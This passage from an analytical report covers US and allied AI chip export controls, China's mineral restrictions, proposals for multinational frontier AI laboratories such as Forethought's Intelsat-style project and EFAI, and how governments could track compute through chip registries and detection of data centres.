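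If ASML first sold the machine to a fab in Taiwan, the fab would need an American licence to resell it to China, because Taiwan is not on the exempt list, unless Taiwan had equivalent controls. The Netherlands would have authority over the resale only if its original licence included a condition on resale.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Allies took part in the controls on chipmaking tools, but the United States alone designed its worldwide system of controls on AI chips. The Biden administration issued this system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in office in January 2025. The rule aimed to keep advanced chips away from adversaries and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

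The US AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the quota.

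Companies could also apply for approval as trusted operators, which let them build beyond the quotas if they met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and reporting. Operators from the United States and its closest allies had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Even top-tier buyers had to sign a certification. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive it before the first shipment, according to JD Supra.

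The tiers caused resentment among partners. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, so Poland had a quota and Germany did not, even though goods move freely between them. Kharon reported that BIS later said the rule would have harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply with most of it. But it only stopped enforcing the rule, and the text remained in the regulations until November 2026. BIS worked on a replacement that would have tied permits to agreements between governments and to each buyer's computing needs, but abandoned it in March 2026, according to The Edge Singapore. Because the quotas never applied, nobody can tell whether they would have kept chips from China or only sent other buyers to Chinese suppliers.

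### What governs chip exports in late 2026

A narrower rule replaced the tiers on 19 November 2026. Under the older controls, Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, because BIS had said that selling computing services was not an export. The new rule closes this gap, which had made the older controls much less effective.

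Suppliers now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to more chips.

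The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. US-based companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Separate licence terms apply to the United Arab Emirates.

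Membership of Pax Silica gave little protection from the rule. Singapore and Israel were both founding members and had just signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration. Yet Singapore is one of the five countries. Israeli chip designers can't obtain the "authorized" status open to those in Taiwan and closer allies, so some face immediate disruption to orders at foreign foundries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

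Host countries can still help enforce the rule. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. BIS threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

A court may have to decide how far the rule reaches. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote computing, which suggests that it doubted whether it already had that authority. The agency now argues that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If courts accept this, operators that relied on BIS's earlier guidance could face penalties.

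Direct sales to China are still possible under the January rule. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. These chips have more computing power than all seven of the EU's planned gigafactories must provide. But the government's records list the licences as approved and not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The head of BIS said in July that very few chips had been delivered.

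Part of the gap arose because China's government at first blocked the imports. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November despite having American approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A licence permits a sale, but the seller, the buyer and the buyer's government must still agree to it.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would take decisions away from the administration. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both houses in April 2026, matters most to other governments.

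The MATCH Act would give the administration 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade allies to adopt the American restrictions on chipmaking tools. If the talks failed and delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to control certain foreign tools itself. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, companies would then also need American licences for repairs and software updates at designated Chinese fabs, and the department's policy would be to refuse them. The exemption that now protects Dutch and Japanese decisions would lose much of its value.

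The Dutch government, backed by the European Commission, is trying to stop the MATCH Act. Its trade minister said the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. In early December the Dutch parliament sent Congress a letter asking it to reconsider the bill, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence law, which almost always passes. Congress had not decided by early December.

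### Effects on China's chips and computing power

The controls have made advanced chips more expensive for China to produce but have not stopped production. SMIC makes processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 on DUV machines. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips made this way work, against the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers for the same number of usable chips, and each wafer takes more machine time because it must be exposed repeatedly. A Bernstein analyst thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits further with these tools.

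The gradual tightening gave Chinese companies time to buy ahead. When governments discuss a control for months before it takes effect, companies can add to the stock of machines it is meant to limit. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Most of these probably make older chips for cars and electronics, and China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips.

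The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented foreign capacity could provide a quarter of China's total AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Renting would then add a third to China's domestic capacity in 2026 and half in 2027. The November rule could take away that much capacity if operators comply. The estimate also suggests that the earlier controls caused a shortage, since Chinese companies had a reason to rent abroad.

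Some chips reach China without a licence, through intermediaries in other countries. Nobody has a reliable count, because sellers and buyers hide these deals. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The case revived interest in export-control bills that had been stuck in Congress for more than a year.

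These figures don't show how much computing power China would have without the controls. China had been trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry for decades before 2022, and its government has sometimes discouraged purchases of American chips. The low yields are the clearest evidence that the controls have had an effect, because Chinese fabs would almost certainly not make advanced chips this way if they could buy extreme ultraviolet machines.

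### China's controls on minerals

China also restricts exports that other countries need. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and for seven rare earths and magnets containing them in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced a rule much like the American one on foreign products. Companies outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for chips of 14 nanometres or smaller.

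A month later, China suspended the October rules for one year as part of a truce with the United States. In return, the United States suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones (Federal Register, 2025). The exchange shows that a threat to mineral supplies can win a concession on technology controls.

The licences introduced in April 2025 stayed in force. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in May 2026, China repeated that it reviews applications for civilian use, but according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*, this did little more than restate existing procedure. Chinese officials can therefore slow deliveries without announcing a ban, and a foreign manufacturer can't easily tell whether a delay is political or administrative.

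### Objections to tighter controls

Toolmakers argue that tighter controls would reduce the revenue they need for research. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of annual sales at risk, far above the usually cited $1–1.5 billion of service revenue, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The actual loss would probably be smaller. Chinese companies had bought machines early to avoid future controls, so sales would have fallen somewhat anyway, and chipmakers elsewhere are short of capacity and may buy some of the machines instead.

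Another objection is that controls help Chinese toolmakers by removing foreign competition. Chinese toolmakers now account for more than 25% of the Chinese market for tools, up from less than 10% in 2021, according to Bernstein estimates in Hindustan Times. Each order that moves to them from ASML also gives them experience that can improve their next machine. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines, Chinese engineers could take them apart and copy them.

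John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out in any case. China's long-standing aims support his view of the direction of its policy, but they don't show how fast it will succeed, and a few years' delay could matter greatly in AI. Controls are easiest to justify for machines that Chinese companies are far from making, such as extreme ultraviolet ones. The case is weaker for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, because Chinese rivals are closer to replacing them and a ban would also reduce the supply of ordinary chips.

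Dutch critics add that the burden is unfair because the United States wants ASML to give up sales but let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The bill's supporters note that it also covers American toolmakers. Applied Materials earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, and American companies have faced some restrictions that their foreign competitors escaped. These points answer the complaint about competition between toolmakers, but not the one about Nvidia's more generous treatment.

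The risk of Chinese retaliation is harder to dismiss. China has limited mineral exports, and in 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If the MATCH Act forced ASML to stop servicing a Chinese fab, the company might have to choose which country's law to break. Supporters of controls can answer that other countries could build mineral refineries sooner and more cheaply than China could replace ASML, so China may lose its leverage first. Until those refineries open, manufacturers in Europe, Japan and South Korea would suffer much of the economic harm from a US decision.

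## Proposals for a frontier AI facility owned by several states

Governments that jointly fund chips, share computing time or coordinate export rules still get their frontier AI from companies, most of them American or Chinese. Some researchers propose that groups of states own an AI developer. They disagree about whether it should work alongside the companies or replace them at the frontier.

A smaller joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is already in preparation. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

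### A CERN for AI

CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share accelerators that none of them would build alone. The call for a "CERN for AI" began with the American scientist Gary Marcus, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). He wanted a large laboratory that would fund ambitious basic research and share the results worldwide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea to hardware. States could split the cost of a large computing cluster, and possibly of chip factories. They could open the cluster to any big research project, or only to work on public goods such as clean energy.

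"CERN for AI" now refers to very different plans. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five concepts for such an organization and found no consistent view of its purpose. Ursula von der Leyen compared the EU's AI gigafactories to CERN, but private consortia will own them. A Commission spokeswoman called the reference to CERN symbolic and said the project was normally for EU countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.

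*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a version that would work only on safety, called the AI Safety Project. It would have its own compute and engineers and would study leading companies' models under agreements with them. The project would not need to develop advanced AI before others, but it would depend on the companies' cooperation.

Physicists have decades of experience with shared machines. The *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (2025) considers a central facility for AI chips and warns of competition for computing time, the cost of moving large datasets and the political difficulty of running the facility.

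### MAGIC, a single authorised developer

*Taking control* (2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people. The consortium's staff would need security clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network.

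*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a global moratorium on training above a set compute limit, with an exception for the shared facility. Companies could still build smaller models. Governments would have to enforce the limit everywhere, but neither the United States nor China has offered to give up its own companies' frontier work. The facility's monopoly would also raise the stakes of each vote among its members, because a member that lost would have no other frontier developer to turn to.

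### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned the first global network of communications satellites. The research organisation Forethought examined its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) and based a proposed AI project on Intelsat in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The later paper is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

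The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join, but could join later. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%.

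The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop the models, but would own the results. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Other countries that accepted this limit would get cheap access and a share of the profits, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

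The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a different US-led partnership, combined with an international AI agency and a treaty on chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such plans rely on verification tools that are not yet good enough.

### A joint project for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some compute but not enough of either to reach the frontier alone. An essay in the Taipei Times (2025) makes a similar case and cites the European governments that pooled capital to build aircraft in the 1970s.

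These countries could use free open models instead, but Abecassis and colleagues argue that some licences forbid military use and that governments may stop companies from releasing the strongest models.

EFAI comes closest to such a partnership. The states plan to pool computing time in a public consortium, which will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. AMD and Germany's Schwarz Digits have pledged more than €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

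| | Intelsat for AGI | Middle-power partnership | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and eight allies; others can buy in | Bridge powers, no fixed list | Seven EU states, open to others |
| Funding | In proportion to equity | Money, compute, data or staff | Company pledges and public computing time |
| Location of chips | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | A few core sites, mainly in member states | Public sites not yet named |
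| Ownership of models | The project | Founders decide; licensing to members assumed | Licences not settled |
| Voting | By equity, with two-thirds needed for major decisions | State oversight of independent managers, no formula | Consortium still in preparation |
| Security | Encrypted models split among founders; kill switches | Less access for outer members | Open science, with details to come |

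The seven states are considering giving EFAI 100 million chip-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. At EuroHPC's illustrative price of €2.50 an hour, the five years of chip time would be worth €1.25 billion. That is more than the project's announced minimum of €1 billion, so the €1 billion probably leaves out much of the chip time or values it at a lower price.

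Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says that the laboratory will work on frontier models, but it can't match the leading companies in scale. If the chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, five years of chip-hours would provide about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in total, which is below the limit at which Forethought's treaty requires permission for a single model. EFAI's planned research is better suited to this amount of computing because it covers new training methods and models of the physical world rather than full-size copies of today's chatbots.

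### What CERN, Intelsat and ITER show

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The table compares how the members of ITER, CERN and early Intelsat divided costs and decision-making power.

| | CERN | Intelsat, 1964–1973 | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | By national income; Germany pays about a fifth | By expected use of the satellites | EU about 45%, six other members about 9% each |
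| Votes | One per member | By expected use; United States about 60% at first | Unanimity on the largest questions, weighted votes on others |
| Contracts | Competitive tender, with some effort to spread orders | Spread among members only if price and quality were competitive | Members' own industries build most of the components |

CERN's largest contributor accepts the same vote as its smallest. This is easier to accept because CERN produces knowledge about particles, which nobody can sell or use as a weapon. CERN planned to finish its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2005, but the project went over budget and the collider did not start until 2008. It broke down within days and began regular work in late 2009.

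ITER's delays are far worse. Its founders expected a first test in 2016, but research is now planned to start in 2034, and cost estimates have risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Part of the trouble is that members pay by supplying parts. Each wants its own industry to learn from the work, so factories on several continents make parts that must fit together. The EU, the largest member, pays the largest share of the extra cost but can't settle the main questions alone.

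An AI facility would buy chips that already exist, so it should be quicker to build than ITER. But delays would harm it more than they harmed CERN, which could still study the same physics in 2009. An AI project four years late would start with outdated chips or have to order new ones.

Intelsat developed quickly. Its members signed the agreement in August 1964, the first satellite flew eight months later, and the network covered every continent by 1969. It helped that COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, had ordered that satellite before the agreement existed. The United States also made signing easier by offering its partners a deal in which it would have most of the power at first and everyone would renegotiate later.

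The first agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European state had to agree. For decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could no longer block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

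The United States still controlled access to rockets after it lost control of the votes in Intelsat. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if the owners did not use it to compete with Intelsat. This condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. A joint AI project that needs American chips would depend on the United States in a similar way, and replacing those chips would probably be harder than building a rocket was.

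### How five states would vote

Suppose five states own an AI facility. State A holds 40% of the votes, B 20%, C and D 15% each, and E 10%. The table lists the smallest groups that can pass or block a decision.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | A with B, C or D; or B, C, D and E together | A with any other state; or B, C and D together |
| At least 67% | A and B with any other state; or A, C and D | A alone; B with C or D; or C, D and E together |
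| More than 50%, and A has a veto | A with B, C or D | A alone; or B, C and D together |
| At least 67%, and A has a veto | Same as without the veto | Same as without the veto |
| More than 50%, and E has a veto | A and E with B, C or D; or B, C, D and E together | E alone; A with B, C or D; or B, C and D together |
| At least 67%, and E has a veto | A, B and E; or A, C, D and E | A alone; E alone; or B with C or D |

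Under the 50% rule, A needs one partner, and B, C or D would each be enough. B therefore has no more influence than C, even though it holds more votes. E can only bring A to exactly 50%, which isn't enough, so E's vote matters only when B, C and D all oppose A.

Under the 67% rule, A needs at least two partners to pass a decision, but it can block any decision alone because the other four hold only 60% of the votes together. A formal veto for supplying the chips would therefore add nothing to A's power. The veto would matter much more if E were the supplier, because E could then block every decision with a tenth of the votes.

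If the five states buy American chips, the US government can refuse an export licence even if the United States is not a member and all five have voted to expand. Every middle-power project would start in this position, whatever its voting rules.

In Forethought's design, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone with its 52%. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means at least five of the other eight. But the paper's draft treaty includes only the requirement for two-thirds of the votes. Shares held by companies carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and the project left those shares out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. Under the treaty's rule, it could then take major decisions alone too, so allies would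 have a real check only if the treaty also required the founders' agreement.

### Would pooling reduce racing?

Developers hurry partly because they expect a rival to get ahead if they slow down. A joint project removes this pressure only among its members. A middle-power partnership would include none of the leaders, so it would add a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope its responsible approach would attract researchers and make other developers raise their standards. That might improve how companies compete, but it gives them no reason to slow down.

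A US-led monopoly could end the race among American companies, provided that members stop training frontier models outside it and can check that others have stopped. China would still be a competitor unless it joined or accepted the limit on outside training. Forethought's proposal would offer countries benefits for accepting, but it also calls for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. China could easily see these larger runs as a reason to speed up.

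Forethought accepts that its plan would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead large enough that the project could pause at dangerous moments. This works only if the members agree to pause once they are ahead. By then they would have a financial reason not to, because they would have invested heavily and would own shares that gain value as the models improve.

### Would public ownership make AI safer?

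A publicly owned laboratory has less need to please investors, but governments have their own reasons to hurry. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities and economic competitiveness among the benefits for members, and either could tempt a government to use a model before its developers understand it well.

In Forethought's design, today's leading AI companies would do the technical work, so governments would still depend on them for much of what officials know about the models. Public ownership would help by giving officials a right to inspect models and data, a right that a regulator may struggle to obtain. Governments would still need enough experts of their own to use that right.

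The last assumption is that the owners could stop a dangerous project. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use them alone, a single member such as New Zealand could shut down the whole project, and so could anyone who gained control of its switch. If several leaders had to agree, the country hosting a data centre might seize it before they reached agreement.

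Openness can also conflict with safety. CERN publishes its results, and EFAI's founders say they want open science. Openness suits most research, but a laboratory can't recall a dangerous model after publishing it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises the same difficulty for joint frontier projects, which would have to build powerful systems while keeping dangerous ones from spreading.

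### Could states afford the frontier?

Abecassis and colleagues projected what the largest training run and the largest computing cluster would cost.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures are probably too low. The cluster projected for 2028 would cost less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for the servers in a one-gigawatt data centre. The projections also cover one run and one cluster, while a leading company may pay for several in a year. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if compute keeps growing as it has. Extending the Abecassis projection to 2030 at the same growth rate gives about $38 billion. These estimates differ too much for a parliament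 to know how much money it would be committing.

Rich states could still pay for one large site. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for one gigawatt, ten states would each pay $850 million a year. South Korea's investment pledge to the United States allows for more than twice the full $8.5 billion each year. Keeping up with the leading cluster would be much harder, because its projected cost nearly doubles every year and members' contributions would have to grow at the same rate, whereas EU budgets are set for seven years at a time.

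Abecassis and colleagues argue that better methods could replace some of the spending, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral have shown, but they admit that both companies' models performed below the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues also counted on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but EuroHPC was still collecting bids for them in December 2026.

Money and chips would not be enough without experienced staff. The memo finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies long ago, so it doesn't show how many would return. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht notes that even rich companies near the frontier are struggling, and that xAI now rents computing power to its competitor Anthropic. Leicht still thinks countries seeking real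 independence have to compete at the frontier, and calls lesser efforts "sovereignty theatre".

### Power, theft, delay and rivals

A project with a monopoly would concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation, which is one of Forethought's main worries. Forethought argues, however, that a coalition of democracies is less likely to abuse AI than a single government, because each member fears the others and will insist on safeguards. This argument is stronger for a coalition of equals than for one in which a single member holds 52%.

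More members also give spies more people and places to target. Forethought proposes encrypting each model and dividing it among the founders, so that at least six of the nine must agree to unlock it. This would protect stored copies well, but a running model would remain exposed, as it would at Stargate UAE. Governments may still guard models better than companies do, especially the five English-speaking founders, which already share intelligence.

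To avoid slow decisions, Abecassis and colleagues would let appointed managers run the project under the members' supervision. Forethought suggests starting with a temporary agreement among a few states, as Intelsat did. Using existing machines can save time. EFAI would do this, and its founders plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027. Before then they have to set up two legal bodies, choose a director and reserve the computing time.

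Countries left out of a joint project may build their own. The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik in 1971 in response to Intelsat. Intersputnik stayed small, but the Soviet Union was behind in satellite technology and had little need for international calls. China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellites. The *Blueprint* estimates that China has about 15% of the world's AI compute, three times the EU's share.

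Some analysts think middle powers should spend their money on something other than a shared frontier facility. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that they buy AI together and agree on standards. Chatham House considers deliberately aligning with the United States or China the most coherent choice for many of them. Alignment costs less than a frontier project, but leaves a country exposed if its partner restricts access. Brookings observes that middle powers fall back on American-led arrangements such as Pax Silica when they have built none of their own. It also notes that France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica.

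Companies can also work together across borders without a treaty or a vote among governments. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, treats a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of the search for alternatives to American and Chinese AI. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, Mistral and ASML promised to develop European computing capacity together, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). However, such deals give the public no ownership of the models and no say in how the companies use them.

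## What control over chips and cloud capacity lets governments check

Governments could inspect a laboratory they owned, but most will not own a frontier developer and need another way to learn who is training large models. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips offer one. AI chips are physical objects, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free. Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can also refuse to supply compute, people can measure and report it, and only a few companies can make the chips.

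### How well the argument holds in 2026

The claim that AI chips depend on a small number of suppliers has held up better than the rest of the argument. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that governments could monitor AI chip production because so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers do the work. They consider a secret fab for frontier chips infeasible for now. But a count that starts at TSMC would miss the processors that SMIC makes for Huawei, so a worldwide count would need China's participation.

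Compute is easy to quantify, though laws measure it in different ways. The EU's AI Act counts the total operations used to train a model. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access counts the computing capacity available to a customer, with a limit equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Someone who knows only a customer's capacity can't tell whether the customer used it to train one large model, train many small ones or just answer users' questions.

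Governments have found it harder to exclude particular buyers. Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China through South-East Asian ports in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That sum would buy roughly 35,000 processors at the price reported for the Gulf states' chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Controls still make chips scarcer in China, but a government can't assume that every exported chip is at the location recorded in its paperwork.

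The evidence on detection is mixed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres, partly because it looked only for large sites. With more work, researchers could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to their owners, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. That is about six times the number needed for the large training run in the example below.

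### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, in 90 days. Each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in training. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the developer needs:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7,776,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 161,000 chips

At about one kilowatt each, including the rest of the server, the chips would draw 161 megawatts, slightly more than the minimum for a large EU gigafactory. Renting them at EuroHPC's illustrative price of €2.50 an hour each would cost about €870 million. Purchases, electricity use and payments on this scale leave many records.

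A developer needs fewer chips if it trains for longer or uses better ones. A year-long run would need about 40,000 H100s. The 90-day run would need about 22,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, each of which EuroHPC counts as 7.26 H100s. An observer who counts chips without checking their type could therefore badly underestimate a site's computing power.

The table applies the same calculation to thresholds in laws and proposals. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for runs above 10²⁷ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a proposal by Scher and colleagues to ban runs above 10²⁴, and proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre to ban those above 10²⁷.

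| Training operations | Where the figure appears | H100s needed for 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Example above | 161,000 | 161 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | Forethought's permit; bans proposed by Miotti and Aguirre | 322,000 | 322 megawatts |

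Satellites can find large data centres but probably not small ones. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four below that size. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers that look out of place beside a fairly small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

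A training run at the EU's threshold can therefore take place in a data centre too small to find reliably with satellites. The run in the example would be much harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. These limits are uncertain because the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

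Finding a building also doesn't show what it is used for. Like AI data centers, cryptocurrency mines use large amounts of electricity around the clock, and the United States has at least 137 of them, some with capacities up to 500 megawatts.

### What companies and host states could observe

Several companies and a government would have records of the 161,000 chips, but each would know about only part of the project.

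| | Could observe | Could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Who ordered the chips and how many it made | Where the finished chips went |
| Chip seller | The product, the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address | Later resales, unless it tracks the chips, and the work they do |
| Cloud firm | The customer, the chips and hours used, and the power and network traffic | What the customer does with other providers, and often the purpose of the work |
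| Host state | Imports, building permits and electricity use | Which foreign customers log in and what they train |

Together, these records could help governments infer how chips are being used. If a seller delivered 161,000 chips to one site, the site drew 160 megawatts and one customer used all its capacity for 90 days, a large training run would be a likely explanation. The customer might instead have been running existing models for millions of users, though a cloud firm could sometimes tell the difference from the network traffic. If a developer owns its data centre, no separate cloud firm can confirm what the developer says it is running.

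None of the four could tell from these records whether the finished model was dangerous, because the number of operations only measures how much computing went into it. To find out what the model can do, a government needs the developer's test results or access to the model.

### Tools that states could attach to supply

A group of states could make such records, or new technical checks, a condition of supplying chips. The table shows the status of each tool as of early December 2026.

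| Tool | Status | Who holds the data | What states would have to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposed; US law requires reports on some sales | BIS, for those sales | Records of production, ownership and resale |
| Customer checks | US law | Suppliers and data centres, which must be able to produce them | Information on who owns companies |
| Reporting above a compute threshold | EU law for developers; proposed for cloud firms | European Commission | A common counting method and the reports |
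| Location verification | In commercial use; a US requirement is before Congress | Nvidia, which can show BIS the results | Location results and access to trusted servers |
| Workload attestation | Hardware checks in use; checks on training still in research | Chip owners and the firms that run the checks | Test results and some access to code and data |
| Site inspection | Some export-control checks; proposed for AI treaties | The inspecting government or company, or a joint body | Access to data centres |

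#### Chip registries

A registry would give each AI chip an ID when it leaves the fab or packaging plant. The seller would record the buyer, and the owner would record where the chip was installed and report moving, selling or scrapping it. Officials could then compare the number of chips made with the number registered. A gap might mean a clerical error, theft or smuggling.

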